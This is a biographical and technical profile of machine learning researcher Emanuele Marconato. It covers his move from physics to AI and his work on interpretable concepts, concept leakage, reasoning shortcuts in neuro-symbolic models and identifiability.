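# Emanuele Marconato: career and research on concepts, neuro-symbolic AI and identifiability

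## How did Emanuele Marconato move from physics to AI research?

Emanuele Marconato is a machine learning researcher who trained as a physicist in Italy and has been a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Copenhagen since September 2026. They study the concepts inside neural networks. In this literature, a concept is a high-level variable that a person could name, such as "red light" or "digit 3", and that a model extracts from raw input such as an image. Engineers often want a model to work through concepts so that a person can follow how it reached a decision. This helps only if the model's "red light" concept actually tracks red lights. Most of Marconato's papers since 2022 bear on when this is true and how to check it.

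### Physics in Padua and Turin

On a personal homepage, Marconato says they are still a physicist "in the heart" and lists two universities, Padua and Turin, without degree titles or dates. Turin probably came second, since Marconato gave its physics department as their affiliation on a paper of February 2021. That paper, written with the Oxford physicist Chiara Marletto, was about whether an experiment could show that gravity is not a classical force.

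General relativity, the best theory of gravity, is classical, so it does not allow superpositions, in which an object is in a combination of several states at once. Physicists had proposed a table-top test that places two masses in superposition near each other and checks whether gravity alone entangles them, producing correlations that no classical account can reproduce. The test relies on a theorem about two quantum systems that interact only through a third system, the mediator. If the two become entangled, the mediator must be non-classical, meaning that it has at least two variables that no single apparatus can measure together to arbitrary accuracy. The theorem assumes locality, or no action at a distance, and "interoperability of information", which is roughly the principle that two systems able to hold information form a joint system that can hold it too. It assumes nothing about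 the mediator's detailed dynamics, so a positive result would exclude even classical theories of gravity that nobody has written down yet.

Two other physicists, Michael Hall and Marcel Reginatto, had offered a counterexample, a hybrid model in which a supposedly classical particle entangles two quantum ones. Marconato and Marletto (2021), in *Vindication of entanglement-based witnesses of non-classicality in hybrid systems*, gave two reasons why it fails. First, the interaction in the model depends on both the middle particle's position and a second variable that does not commute with it. Hall and Reginatto had stipulated that this second variable is not observable, but confirming the entanglement by measuring the two outer particles also measures that variable indirectly, so the middle particle is non-classical. Second, the model breaks locality, because an operation on one outer particle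 can change the momentum of the distant middle one. The MaRDI portal, an index of mathematical research, lists the paper under *Journal of Physics A* in its *Emanuele Marconato* entry.

Hall and Reginatto were not persuaded, and Marletto and Marconato answered their reply in a second paper, *Response to a comment on "Vindication of entanglement-based witnesses in hybrid quantum systems"* (2021). Hall and Reginatto considered the theorem's reliance on no action at a distance a weakness. Marletto and Marconato argued that quantum theory and general relativity both already meet this requirement, so a model that violates it cannot faithfully describe either. They also rejected a new example that used quantum bits, because its starting state includes correlations between the mediator and the outer systems, which the experimental protocol forbids.

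The second paper no longer lists Marconato's affiliation as Turin, but as the computer science department at Pisa and the department of information engineering and computer science at Trento. He therefore changed fields between February and December 2021, while the argument about gravity was still going on.

### A doctorate with two universities

The two new affiliations belong to a single doctorate. Italy's national PhD programme in artificial intelligence consists of five federated courses, which together involve 61 universities and research institutions. Each course has its own area of application and its own lead university, as the University of Trento sets out:

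| Area | Lead university |
|---|---|
| Health and life sciences | Campus Bio-Medico, Rome |
| Industry 4.0 | Politecnico di Torino |
| Security and cybersecurity | Sapienza, Rome |
| Environment and agriculture | Naples Federico II |
| Society | Pisa |

Marconato was in the first intake of the Society area, which began in the academic year 2021/22. Pisa administers the area and awards its degrees, while students do their research at a host institution, which for Marconato was Trento. The area's stated topics include explainable AI, the study of how to make a model's decisions understandable to people.

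Marconato's supervisor was Andrea Passerini of Trento, with Stefano Teso, also of Trento, and Adriano Barra as co-supervisors. Trento has advertised doctoral projects with Passerini as contact on explanations suited to human cognition, joint decision-making by people and learning algorithms, and the trustworthiness of large pretrained models, partly through methods that combine neural networks with logic. Teso works on closely related questions and divides their time between the computer science department and CIMeC, Trento's centre for mind and brain sciences. Passerini and Teso also supervised the master's thesis of Samuele Bortolotti, a frequent co-author of Marconato's. Bortolotti's *Short Résumé* lists the thesis, "From Models to Arguments and Back", and an internship in Trento's Structured Machine Learning Group on a debugging method in which a machine and its user exchange arguments.

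One of three projects that Trento co-financed in the programme's first year, "Human-cognition aware explainable AI", closely resembles Marconato's later work. The computer science department and CIMeC were to run it jointly, with Passerini as the contact. The project aimed to involve people in the learning process through a dialogue in which user and machine improve their mutual understanding, and to design explanations around the limits of human cognition. Trento's description does not name the student who took the place, so the resemblance is at most a hint that it was Marconato.

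The thesis is titled *Learning Concepts with the Right Semantics: Reasoning Shortcuts and Human-Machine Alignment*. "Alignment" here means a match between a model's concepts and a person's, not the better-known problem of giving AI systems acceptable goals. In the abstract, Marconato (2025) states two contributions. The first is an account of reasoning shortcuts, in which a model reaches correct answers through poor concepts, together with ways to address them. The second is a formal framework for testing the quality of learned concepts and a class of models that improve that quality with techniques from representation learning, the study of how networks encode their inputs.

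The examination session took place on 18 February 2025, according to Pisa's record. A day later, the Italian news agency ANSA reported in *All'Università di Pisa proclamati i primi nove dottori in IA* (2025) that the university had awarded the Society area's first nine doctorates, including Marconato's. The nine had spent three years on subjects including smart cities, fashion, conversational agents and the understanding of AI models. According to ANSA, the area takes about 50 students a year and receives more than three times as many applications.

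### From Trento to Copenhagen

Marconato stayed at Trento as a researcher after the doctorate. According to their homepage, they hold that post and will soon move to Copenhagen. A journal article from July 2026 still listed their Trento address.

Marconato has since moved to the University of Copenhagen. The university's *new names* (2026), a running list of arrivals in mathematics, lists him as a postdoc in the section of Statistics and Probability Theory from 7 September 2026 to 6 September 2028, hosted by associate professor Sebastian Weichwald. Weichwald came to Copenhagen as a postdoc in 2019 and, when the university published *Sebastian Weichwald, assistant professor* (2021), was working in the Copenhagen Causality Lab, a group within the same section. Marconato's entry does not name a laboratory.

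Marconato had written a paper with Weichwald and Luigi Gresele by the end of 2024, while he was still a doctoral student at Trento and before he took the job. Gresele, who researches the causal and statistical side of representation learning, had joined Weichwald in January of that year, as the university announced in *Luigi Gresele, postdoc* (2024).

### The basic ideas, in one driving example

A self-driving car has to decide from a dashcam image whether to stop. An ordinary neural network would go straight from pixels to "stop" or "go", which would make it hard to tell why it stopped. A concept-based model has two parts. The concept extractor estimates whether certain concepts are present in the image, here a green light, a red light and a pedestrian. The inference layer then computes the decision from those estimates alone. The best-known design of this kind is the concept bottleneck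 model, which usually learns both parts from data.

In a neuro-symbolic predictor the second part applies logical rules that people supply in advance, the prior knowledge. Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, use a simplified traffic rule:

K = (pedestrian ∨ red light ⇔ stop)

The symbol ∨ means "or", and ⇔ means "exactly when", so the car must stop exactly when there is a pedestrian or a red light. The model needs a neural part because nobody could write such a rule for pixels. The logical part is attractive because a designer can write down a safety requirement and have the model's decisions comply with it, without the model having to learn the rule from examples.

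In their illustration the extractor looks at an image and gives a red light probability 0.9, a pedestrian 0.2 and a green light 0.1, and treats the three as independent. An inference layer that reasons with probabilities then adds up the cases in which the rule requires a stop. The easiest way is to take the one case in which it does not, when both red light and pedestrian are absent:

p(stop) = 1 − (1 − 0.9) × (1 − 0.2) = 0.92

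The general form is a sum over all combinations of concepts c, where x is the image and y the decision:

p(y | x; K) = Σ_c p(y | c; K) · p(c | x)

The last factor comes from the neural network, and the factor before it comes from the rules.

Suppose the training images are labeled only "stop" or "go". Training then compares only the 0.92 with the label, not the 0.9 or the 0.2. A network that gave 0.2 for the red light and 0.9 for the pedestrian would also arrive at 0.92 and fit the example just as well. If it swaps the two concepts throughout, it has learned a reasoning shortcut. Its decisions match the training labels as well as any model's could, but its concepts do not mean what their names suggest. One remedy is concept supervision, which means training on examples with both the concepts and the decision labeled, but somebody has to produce those extra labels. To judge the result, researchers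 compare the learned concepts with the ground-truth concepts that generated the data, such as whether there really was a pedestrian in the road.

Identifiability is the general form of this worry. Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2025), in *All or None*, give the standard definition. Let θ stand for everything that specifies a model internally, and p_θ for the probabilities that it assigns to outputs. The model is identifiable up to an equivalence relation ~ if

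p_θ = p_θ′ implies θ ~ θ′

In words, two models that behave identically can differ internally only in ways that the relation ~ permits. The choice of relation matters because some internal differences do more harm than others. A network encodes an input as a vector of numbers, called its representation, and for many purposes it does no harm if two networks list those numbers in a different order. The two driving networks above make the same decisions from different concepts, so the stop-and-go labels do not identify the concepts unless ~ treats exchanging "pedestrian" and "red light" as harmless too.

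This somewhat resembles the gravity theorem, which also draws a conclusion about a hidden part of a system from measurable quantities and a few stated assumptions. The two share little mathematics, though, and the resemblance is easy to overstate.

### Publications since 2022

Marconato's page on dblp, a computer science bibliography, starts in 2022, the year after the change of field. Marconato sorts their selected papers into three groups, which overlap in time and subject. For example, Marconato tags one of the 2023 neuro-symbolic papers with "identifiability", a year before the first paper in the group of that name. The groups differ more clearly in their co-authors, since Passerini and Teso are on nearly all the papers in the first two groups and none in the third.

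- Concept-based models, from 2022. *GlanceNets* (NeurIPS 2022) proposed a model designed to keep unintended information out of its concepts. A workshop paper of the same year dealt with concept bottleneck models that forget old concepts as they learn new tasks. *Interpretability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (*Entropy*, 2023) set out a causal account of when people can understand a learned concept. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* followed as a preprint in 2025 and in the journal *Machine Learning* in 2026.
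- Neuro-symbolic AI and reasoning shortcuts, from 2023. A paper on learning a series of tasks in turn (ICML 2023) came first, then the more general analysis by Marconato, Teso and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*. In 2024 came *BEARS*, a method for making models less confident in concepts that a shortcut may affect, and a benchmark suite with Bortolotti as first author. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (preprint 2025) extended the question to models that must learn their inference layer too. The overview that supplied the driving example appeared in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in July 2026.
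- Identifiability of representations, from 2024. *All or None* was a preprint in 2024 and a paper at the AISTATS conference in 2025. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (preprint 2025), with Beatrix Nielsen as first author, took up models whose outputs are close but not equal. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues' *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) continued that work with a different measure of closeness, for the ICML conference of 2026.

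## When can people understand the concepts a model has learned?

In the driving example, the network's concept named "red light" might not actually represent red lights. Before 2022, designers of concept-based models relied largely on rules of thumb to make concepts interpretable. Some pushed each concept to respond to only a few images or to be unrelated to the others, and some tied each concept to a concrete training example. In *GlanceNets*, Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2022) objected that these heuristics rest on unclear notions of what makes a concept interpretable. Concept supervision is more direct, but a concept can fit its labels well and still carry information that does not belong to it.

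Their definition starts from the generative factors that produce an image, such as the shape, size and position of an object. The factors that people can name are the ground-truth concepts. A learned concept is interpretable if it is aligned with one of them, meaning it depends on that factor alone and rises or falls steadily as the factor changes. A variable that blends head tilt, hair color and nose size is not interpretable, because a user could not say exactly what it means.

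### How a GlanceNet works

A GlanceNet contains a variational auto-encoder, a pair of networks in which an encoder compresses an image x into a short vector z and a decoder tries to redraw the image from z. One part of the vector, z_J, holds the concepts. The other part holds whatever else the decoder needs. A linear layer computes the label y from z_J alone, so a user can see how much each concept contributed to a decision. Training maximizes the average of

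log p(x | z) + log p(y | z_J) − β · KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z | y))

The first term is high when the decoder reconstructs the image well, and the second is high when the model predicts the right label. The KL term, weighted by β, measures how far the encoder's output q is from a prior with one cluster for each class. On images with concept labels, training also penalizes any mismatch between those labels and z_J. The model needs concept labels because earlier research had shown that unsupervised learning alone cannot guarantee disentangled concepts, but labeling a small share of the images can be enough.

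The last component is open-set recognition, which detects inputs unlike anything in the training data. The encoded image must be close enough to the center of some class's cluster, and the redrawn image must be close enough to the original. Marconato and colleagues set each limit so that 95% of the training images pass. If an input fails either check, the model does not classify it. In their illustration, a network trained only on handwritten 4s and 5s rejects a 3 because its encoding is far from both clusters, and an 8 because the decoder redraws it badly.

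To test alignment, Marconato and colleagues compared GlanceNets with concept bottleneck models of the same architecture. They used dSprites (simple black-and-white shapes), MPI3D (objects held by a robotic arm) and CelebA (photographs of celebrities), and supplied concept labels for between 1% and 100% of the training images. They then fitted a linear regression that predicts the true factors from the learned concepts. If b_ji is the share of concept j's weight that falls on factor i, the entropy

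H_j = −Σ_i b_ji log b_ji

is zero when the concept bears on a single factor, and grows as the weight spreads over several. The alignment score is 1 minus a weighted average of these entropies.

GlanceNets scored higher in 13 of 15 comparisons, with similar label accuracy. Their lead ranged from about 8 percentage points on MPI3D to 15 on dSprites, and on both datasets the two models aligned well with only 1% of the concept labels. But these datasets contain nearly every combination of factors, unlike real data. On CelebA, GlanceNets led by almost 8 points with all the concept labels, the two models were about level with 10%, and neither aligned well with 1%.

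### Concept leakage

Concept leakage occurs when a learned concept contains unintended information that affects the prediction. Marconato and colleagues repeated a test by Mahinpei and colleagues in which a model trains only on images of 4s and 5s, with full concept labels, and learns one concept for each digit. The researchers then tried to tell from these two concepts alone whether other digits were odd or even. The other digits get different scores on the two concepts, and a simple classifier can learn which scores tend to go with even digits. If the concepts captured only whether a digit is a 4 or a 5, a 7 and an 8 would get the same scores, and the classifier could not tell which was even.

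The leakage score was 2 × |accuracy − ½|, which is zero for random guessing. The concept bottleneck model scored about 28%, equivalent to an accuracy of 64%, and the GlanceNet about 2%.

Almost all of this improvement came from rejecting unfamiliar digits. A GlanceNet without open-set recognition leaked about 30%, slightly more than the bottleneck model. The full version rejected roughly 85% of the unfamiliar digits, and the researchers gave each rejected digit a random label, which limits the leakage score to about 15% whatever the concepts contain. So a GlanceNet's concepts for "4" and "5" seem to hold as much stray information as the bottleneck model's, but the network mostly does not use them on unfamiliar digits. A second test, on dSprites, gave a similar result. The models trained on shapes near the center of the image and then had to classify shapes by position. Leakage was 80% for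 the bottleneck model, 98% for the GlanceNet without open-set recognition, and negligible for the full version.

Marconato and colleagues traced the leakage to a change in the data. Some factors vary during training while others, which are statistically related to them, stay fixed. The better a concept matches the factors that vary, the more it can reveal about the others once they vary too. Extra labels for the known concepts therefore do not help and can make the leakage worse.

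### The person as a second observer

*GlanceNets* assumed that people understand some of the generative factors. In *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023) dropped this assumption and included the person in their formal model. The generative factors G produce an observation, which the machine turns into its representation M and the person turns into a vocabulary of their own concepts, H.

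H can differ a lot from G. The factors that make an apple look ripe are biological processes that few people know about, while almost everyone understands "red". A color-blind person may not be able to distinguish wavelengths of light that shaped the image. People also differ, so an explanation with the word "intraepithelial" may suit a doctor but mean nothing to the patient. On this view, a concept is interpretable to a particular person, and the test is whether that person and the machine can use it to communicate.

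The paper makes this precise with a name transfer game:

1. The person gets a set of knobs, each controlling one property that they can name, such as the color or size of an object in an image. They also get a display of the machine's variables.
2. They turn one knob, say "size", and leave the others alone.
3. They watch which variables change, and in which direction.
4. If a variable responds to this knob only, and in a way that they can anticipate, they call it "size" too.

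Concept alignment is the condition under which names keep their meaning in this transfer. Real images do not come with knobs, so researchers usually run annotated images through the model and look for variables that match the annotations. In the simplest case, in which turning one knob does not move another, the definition requires every variable M_j that is supposed to be interpretable to have the form

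M_j = μ_j(G_π(j), N_j)

Here π(j) is the one factor that belongs to variable j, N_j is independent noise, and μ_j is a function with two properties:

- **D1.** As long as G_π(j) stays fixed, M_j does not change, even if somebody forcibly changes all the other factors.
- **D2.** Averaged over the noise, M_j always rises or always falls as G_π(j) increases.

The same definition works if we replace G with H, the person's concepts. Marconato and colleagues prove that D1 is equivalent to disentanglement, the property that each learned variable depends on only one factor. The word "forcibly" is needed because factors can be correlated and still disentangled. For example, baldness and beards may often occur together in photographs, but shaving off a beard doesn't change whether someone is bald.

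Disentanglement alone is not enough for the game. Suppose a variable depends only on an object's size, but takes the values 7, 2, 9 and 4 as the size goes from 1 to 4. The variable satisfies D1, but a user who saw it drop from 9 to 4 would be unlikely to guess that the object had grown. D2 rules this out, so alignment is strictly stronger than disentanglement.

The paper then loosens the definition for more complicated cases. A machine may store an object's position as an angle and a distance, while a person thinks in left-right and up-down. Names can therefore transfer between whole blocks of variables, if the person can understand the conversion. Which conversions are understandable depends on the person, and the paper gives no general criterion. Factors can also cause changes in one another. For example, heating metal changes its color, so changing the temperature should also change the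 machine's color variable.

The framework also gives a more general account of leakage. Take a label that depends only on factors the concepts are not supposed to encode. Leakage is then

Λ = (best fit to the label using the concepts) − (best fit without them)

with fit measured as average log-likelihood. Marconato and colleagues prove that Λ is zero for aligned concepts. Other researchers had blamed leakage on the use of continuous numbers for yes-or-no concepts, as when a model tells cats from dogs by "fur" and "tail", which both animals have. On the new account, the numbers are harmless if "fur" really encodes nothing but fur. The guarantee covers only inputs on which the concepts are in fact aligned, though. A network that has seen shapes only in the center of an image may lose its alignment near the edges, which is why a GlanceNet still needs to reject unfamiliar inputs.

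*Interpretability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* names two major downsides of GlanceNets. They seek alignment with the generative factors, although the person's vocabulary is what matters, and they need a moderate but non-trivial number of concept annotations. Each problem makes the other worse, because the annotations should ideally come from the person who will use the model. Crowd workers cannot replace a medical specialist, and labels gathered online or from a language model may mix several people's meanings. The paper suggests training on generic labels first and then asking the user for a few more, especially for the least aligned concepts. It is still an open question how to estimate which concepts are least aligned without full annotations.

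The 2023 paper is purely theoretical and does not test the game with people. According to the paper, a user can still fail to understand aligned concepts if they are inattentive or overloaded with information. Alignment also doesn't have to be perfect. For example, a model that sorts apples by ripeness needs a sound concept of "red" but hardly needs one of "blue".

D1 and D2 concern only what an AI system's variables stand for, so concept alignment does not cover the system's goals. A system could share all of a person's concepts and still pursue goals the person would reject. Marconato's *Research* page lists only technical papers, none on AI risk or governance.

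### Can foundation models replace the annotators?

Since expert labels are expensive, several groups use vision-language models, large pretrained models that handle both images and text, to label concepts instead. Usually, a vision-language model annotates the training images with a list of concepts, a smaller network learns to reproduce these annotations, and a linear layer learns to predict the label from the network's concepts. Debole, Barbiero and colleagues (2026), with Marconato as joint last author, examined how this affects the concepts in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*

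CLIP annotates an image by scoring how similar it is to a phrase such as "black wing", Grounding DINO by looking for the described object and drawing a box around it, and LLaVA by answering a yes-or-no question about the image. In the original designs, a language model often wrote the list of concepts too, and its lists for bird photographs included "a Mohs hardness of 10" and "a loud, harsh cry". Debole and colleagues instead gave every model the list the human annotators had used.

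They tested on three image collections. In Shapes3d, a set of computer-drawn scenes, the task was to detect a red pill-shaped object using 42 concepts. In CelebA it was to predict the recorded gender using 39 concepts, and in CUB to distinguish 200 classes of birds using 112 concepts. The quality of the annotators varied widely. On CUB, 97% of Grounding DINO's positive annotations were right, and it found 90% of the concepts present. On Shapes3d, only about 32% of CLIP's positive annotations were right, and it found about 30% of the concepts present, although the study rates it the best annotator there. This may be because such artificial images were rare in its training data.

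The study measured four aspects of concept quality:

- Accuracy is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which shows how reliably a concept scores higher on images that have the property than on images that lack it.
- Disentanglement uses the same entropy idea as the GlanceNets test, with a more flexible predictor than linear regression.
- Impurity compares the relations among the learned concepts with those among the true ones.
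- Leakage has a new measure. It ranks the concepts from least to most correlated with the label and trains two simple classifiers on the first concept, then on the first two, and so on. One classifier gets the true concepts and the other the learned ones. If the learned concepts predict the label better, they contain something extra, and the measure averages these gaps on a scale from 0 to 1.

The table gives the results for four of the five models. F1 is a measure of label accuracy with a maximum of 1.

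| Images | Source of concept labels | Label F1 | Concept AUC | Leakage | Disentanglement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3d | Original annotations | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.18 | 0.99 |
| | CLIP | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.28 |
| | Grounding DINO | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| | LLaVA | 0.54 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| CelebA | Original annotations | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.74 |
| | CLIP | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.29 |
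| | Grounding DINO | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.92 | 0.21 |
| | LLaVA | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.39 |
| CUB | Original annotations | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| | CLIP | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| | Grounding DINO | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.02 | 0.60 |
| | LLaVA | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.02 | 0.27 |

Models often predicted labels well despite having poor concepts. On CelebA, all three models using machine annotations predicted the label at least as well as the model using the original annotations, although their concepts were much less accurate. Only Grounding DINO on CUB, where its annotations were good, came close to the original annotations in concept quality.

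Random scores normally give an AUC of 0.5, so many of these concepts did worse than chance, which the study treats simply as low accuracy. Low leakage can just mean that a model predicts labels poorly, as with Grounding DINO on Shapes3d. LLaVA's leakage of 0.99 on CelebA may partly come from the way the researchers questioned it. According to the study's preprint, by Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), the prompt gave the class of the image before the question about the concept. On CelebA the class is the gender label that the final model has to predict, so LLaVA's answers about lipstick or a goatee could reflect the label it had just been given.

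In the study's analysis of 75 trained models, concept accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.86 with disentanglement and −0.76 with impurity. This fits poorly with the abstract's conclusion that concept accuracy and quality "are not strongly correlated". Leakage is the exception, since it was unrelated to either disentanglement or impurity. A developer who checks only concept accuracy would learn a fair amount about disentanglement but could easily miss leakage.

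Debole and colleagues expect that larger vision-language models might annotate better, though they would need more computing power. The models they used were small or old even when the study appeared, so the results are weak evidence about what current models could do. Better annotators would not prevent leakage by themselves, however, because the model that used the original annotations leaked too. Its leakage was worst on CelebA, where the concepts "big lips" and "bald" contributed most.

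In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, De Santis and colleagues (2026) start by extracting concepts that an ordinary network has already learned. They have a multimodal language model name and annotate these concepts, and to control leakage they limit how many contribute to each decision. They report better predictions than earlier concept bottleneck models at the same limit. The language model takes the user's place in the name transfer game, so the user still has to check whether its names mean what the user thinks they mean.

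## How can a model give right answers from wrong concepts?

Marconato came to reasoning shortcuts through continual learning, in which a model learns several tasks one after another. They worked on this with Gianpaolo Bontempo, Elisa Ficarra, Simone Calderara, Passerini and Teso. The 2022 workshop paper was about forgetting. The 2023 ICML paper added the problem that a model can solve the first task with the wrong concepts and then carry them into the next. In their 2026 overview, Marconato and colleagues give the example of a driving network that confuses pedestrians with red lights. If a later task adds the rule "stop at a stop sign", the network may start to treat stop signs as red lights too. The remedy in the 2023 paper was to label some concepts and keep rehearsing old ones during later tasks.

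Other researchers had also encountered shortcuts, with scattered examples going back to at least 2018. In *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, Marconato, Teso and Passerini (2023) credit both the ICML paper and Zenan Li and colleagues with showing that accurate models can rely on wrong concepts. Li and colleagues proposed a training objective that encourages a model to learn concepts that satisfy the rules. Marconato and colleagues objected that unintended concepts can also satisfy the rules, and that the objective spreads probability over all of them.

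### What makes an error a shortcut

This objection comes from the general analysis that Marconato, Passerini and Teso published at the NeurIPS conference of 2023 with Antonio Vergari of the University of Edinburgh. It puts the idea of a reasoning shortcut, the best possible fit to the training labels with the wrong concepts, into symbols:

L(θ) = max L(θ′) and p_θ(C | X) ≠ p*(G | X)

where L is the average log-likelihood of the labels, X the input, C the learned concepts and G the ground-truth concepts. Since a shortcut already fits the labels as well as possible, further training gives the model no reason to abandon it. More examples of the same kind don't help either.

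A shortcut is harmless if people only need accurate decisions that obey the rules, but it causes problems when they interpret the concepts or reuse them. For example, a car may stop for a pedestrian but report a red light as the reason. If engineers then reuse its concept extractor in an ambulance, which is allowed to cross red lights in an emergency, the ambulance may not stop for people in the road. Shortcuts also undermine formal verification, which Paolo Morettin of Trento, a co-author of the overview, has studied. A proof that a car always stops when it detects the concept "pedestrian" does not show that it stops for actual pedestrians if the concept does not track them.

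### Counting the solutions

Marconato and colleagues found a formula for the number of shortcuts in a task, which applies before anyone has trained a model. Let g be a combination of true concepts, such as "pedestrian, no red light", and β(g) the label that the rules assign to it. A network that is certain about its concepts amounts to a table α that replaces each g with a learned combination α(g). The number of tables that fit the labels is

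N = Σ_α 1{β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data}

The expression 1{…} equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, so the sum counts how many of the tables that the network could learn always lead to the right label. One of them is the intended table, which leaves every g unchanged, and the other N − 1 are shortcuts.

Three bits can be combined in eight ways, four with an odd sum and four with an even sum. If the label is whether the sum is odd, an unrestricted network can replace each combination with any of the four that share its label and still predict every label correctly. This gives 4⁸ = 65,536 optimal solutions, only one of which is intended. The training data already contain every combination, so collecting more would not reduce that number.

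Restricting the network helps a great deal. The next two counts are simple arithmetic from the formula, not published figures:

- **A separate table for each bit leaves 4 solutions.** Each table must either copy its bit or flip it, since a table that ignored its bit would lose the parity. Only an even number of flips preserves the parity, so the network can flip no bits or any one of the three pairs.
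- **One shared table for all bits leaves 1 solution.** The network must now copy all three bits or flip all three, and three flips change the parity.

The shared table does not always work. With two bits, flipping both preserves the parity, so one shortcut survives.

The formula also shows the four causes of shortcuts:

- **The rules.** If each label follows from only one combination of concepts, right labels force right concepts. "Stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light" allows three combinations for "stop".
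- **The training data.** A model that has seen only 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5 can read the 2 as a 4, the 3 as a 1, the 4 as a 3 and the 5 as a 6. Adding 5 + 5 = 10 and 3 + 5 = 8 rules out every reading but the right one.
- **The training objective.** If the model must also redraw the image from its concepts, for example, it can no longer give two different digits the same name.
- **The architecture.** The design of the network determines which tables it can learn at all, as in the parity example.

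The count rests on strong assumptions. The input must determine the true concepts unambiguously, which a foggy dashcam image may not do. The rules must be correct and give exactly one label for each combination of concepts, the learned concepts must have the same possible values as the true ones, and training must reach the best possible fit. The formula also covers only networks that predict concepts with complete certainty. For systems that reason with probabilities, Marconato and colleagues prove that every other optimal solution is a mixture of the ones counted, so these systems have no shortcuts if the formula gives none.

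### The 2023 experiments

Marconato and colleagues tested three neuro-symbolic systems. DeepProbLog adds up probabilities over combinations of concepts, as in the driving example with the 0.92. The Semantic Loss uses the rules only during training, to penalize concepts that contradict the label. Logic Tensor Networks replace "true" and "false" with degrees of truth. They note in the preprint of the overview that all three systems follow ordinary logic once the concepts are certain, so changing the system does not remove the shortcuts that the formula counts.

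In one test the systems had to add two handwritten digits, and the training data included every pair of digits. The researchers trained each system repeatedly until they had 30 near-optimal models. Shortcuts affected 96.7% of the DeepProbLog models, 82.9% of those with the Semantic Loss and all the Logic Tensor Networks. Shortcuts also affected every model trained on three-bit parity. When the researchers forced the networks to be disentangled, so that each learned concept depended on one true concept, shortcuts affected none of the models in either task.

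A result by Wang, Tsamoura and Roth helps explain why addition is so easy to repair. If the same network reads both digits, it can't confuse one digit with another without getting some sums wrong, because pairs of equal digits (0 + 0, 1 + 1, 2 + 2 and so on) all have different sums. In two-bit parity, the pairs 0, 0 and 1, 1 have the same label, and the network can swap 0 and 1 and still give the right answers.

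Disentanglement was not enough when the data were incomplete. In a second addition task, the models were trained on only 16 of the 100 digit pairs, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd ones. On a scale from 0 to 100, the three systems had label F1 scores between 85 and 99 but concept scores below 1. No single remedy worked for all three. Combining concept labels, reconstruction and a term that spreads predictions over more concepts raised the concept score to 96.2 for DeepProbLog and 98.5 for Logic Tensor Networks, but only to 47.2 for the Semantic Loss. This may be because the Semantic Loss predicts the label with a separate neural layer, which can more easily fit the labels despite poor concepts.

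The most realistic test used BDD-OIA, a collection of real driving scenes with four possible actions and 21 yes-or-no concepts. Marconato and colleagues used only DeepProbLog for it, because it guarantees that decisions obey the rules.

| Model | Label F1 | Concept F1 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| with entropy term | 72.1 | 48.1 |
| with concept supervision | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| with both | 68.3 | 61.7 |
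| CBM-AUC, a bottleneck model without the rules | 70.8 | 62.1 |

Concept supervision raised the concept score by 21 points and lowered the label score by about 3. The concept score was still only near 60, so shortcuts can't fully explain why the original score was so low. Some of the concept labels were bad. For many left turns, the annotations marked the concepts needed for the decision as absent, and supervision did not help there. CBM-AUC scored slightly higher on concepts than any version of DeepProbLog and lost little accuracy, but it also learns extra concepts without labels, and these would be harder for a person to interpret.

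### Remedies and their costs

The overview compares ten remedies. The table lists the main ones, with "yes" for those that provably reduce the number of shortcuts under the theory's assumptions.

| Remedy | Provably fewer shortcuts? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Label the concepts | Yes | Expensive, and may require every combination |
| Label a few typical examples of each concept | Yes | Concepts must form clear clusters |
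| Train on several tasks with shared concepts | Yes | Suitable tasks are hard to find |
| Process each object separately | Yes | The model must first isolate the objects |
| Reconstruct the input | Yes | Hard for real scenes, and still allows swapped concepts |
| Give altered copies of an image the same concepts | No | Mainly prevents merged concepts, not swapped ones |
| Spread predictions evenly over the concepts | No | Cheap, but the concepts can still be wrong |
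| Add stricter rules | No | Needs expertise, and some rules leave no room for change |

The parity task can require extensive labeling. By the formulas in Marconato and colleagues' short paper, an unrestricted network needs concept labels for all eight combinations, because with seven labeled it can still map the last one to any of the four combinations with the same parity. Requiring perfect reconstruction forces the network to keep the combinations distinct, which alone cuts the number of solutions from 65,536 to 4! × 4! = 576. Labels for six combinations, three of each parity, then determine the other two. The number of combinations doubles with each additional yes-or-no concept, so labeling them all soon becomes impractical.

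Adding a second task can take much less effort if a suitable one exists. In another small test from 2023, models that learned only to add digits had concept scores of about 0, while models that learned to predict both the sum and the product scored between 98.3 and 99.8. But the choice of task matters. In an example from the overview, asking which of two digits is greater rules out one shortcut but leaves another.

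Researchers have tried four of the ten remedies, including concept supervision, on BDD-OIA, and none removed every shortcut. Finding a remedy that works without a lot of labeling is still an open problem, according to Marconato and colleagues.

### Warning users and testing tasks

If concept labels are too expensive, a model can at least show which of its concepts are doubtful. Ordinary neuro-symbolic predictors do this badly because they tend to be very confident even in poor concepts. BEARS (2024) trains several concept extractors and encourages them to find different solutions. One may treat pedestrians as red lights while another does the reverse, but both have to recognize green lights. Their average is therefore uncertain about pedestrians and red lights but confident about green lights. Usually 5 to 10 extractors are enough, and people can then label the most uncertain concepts first.

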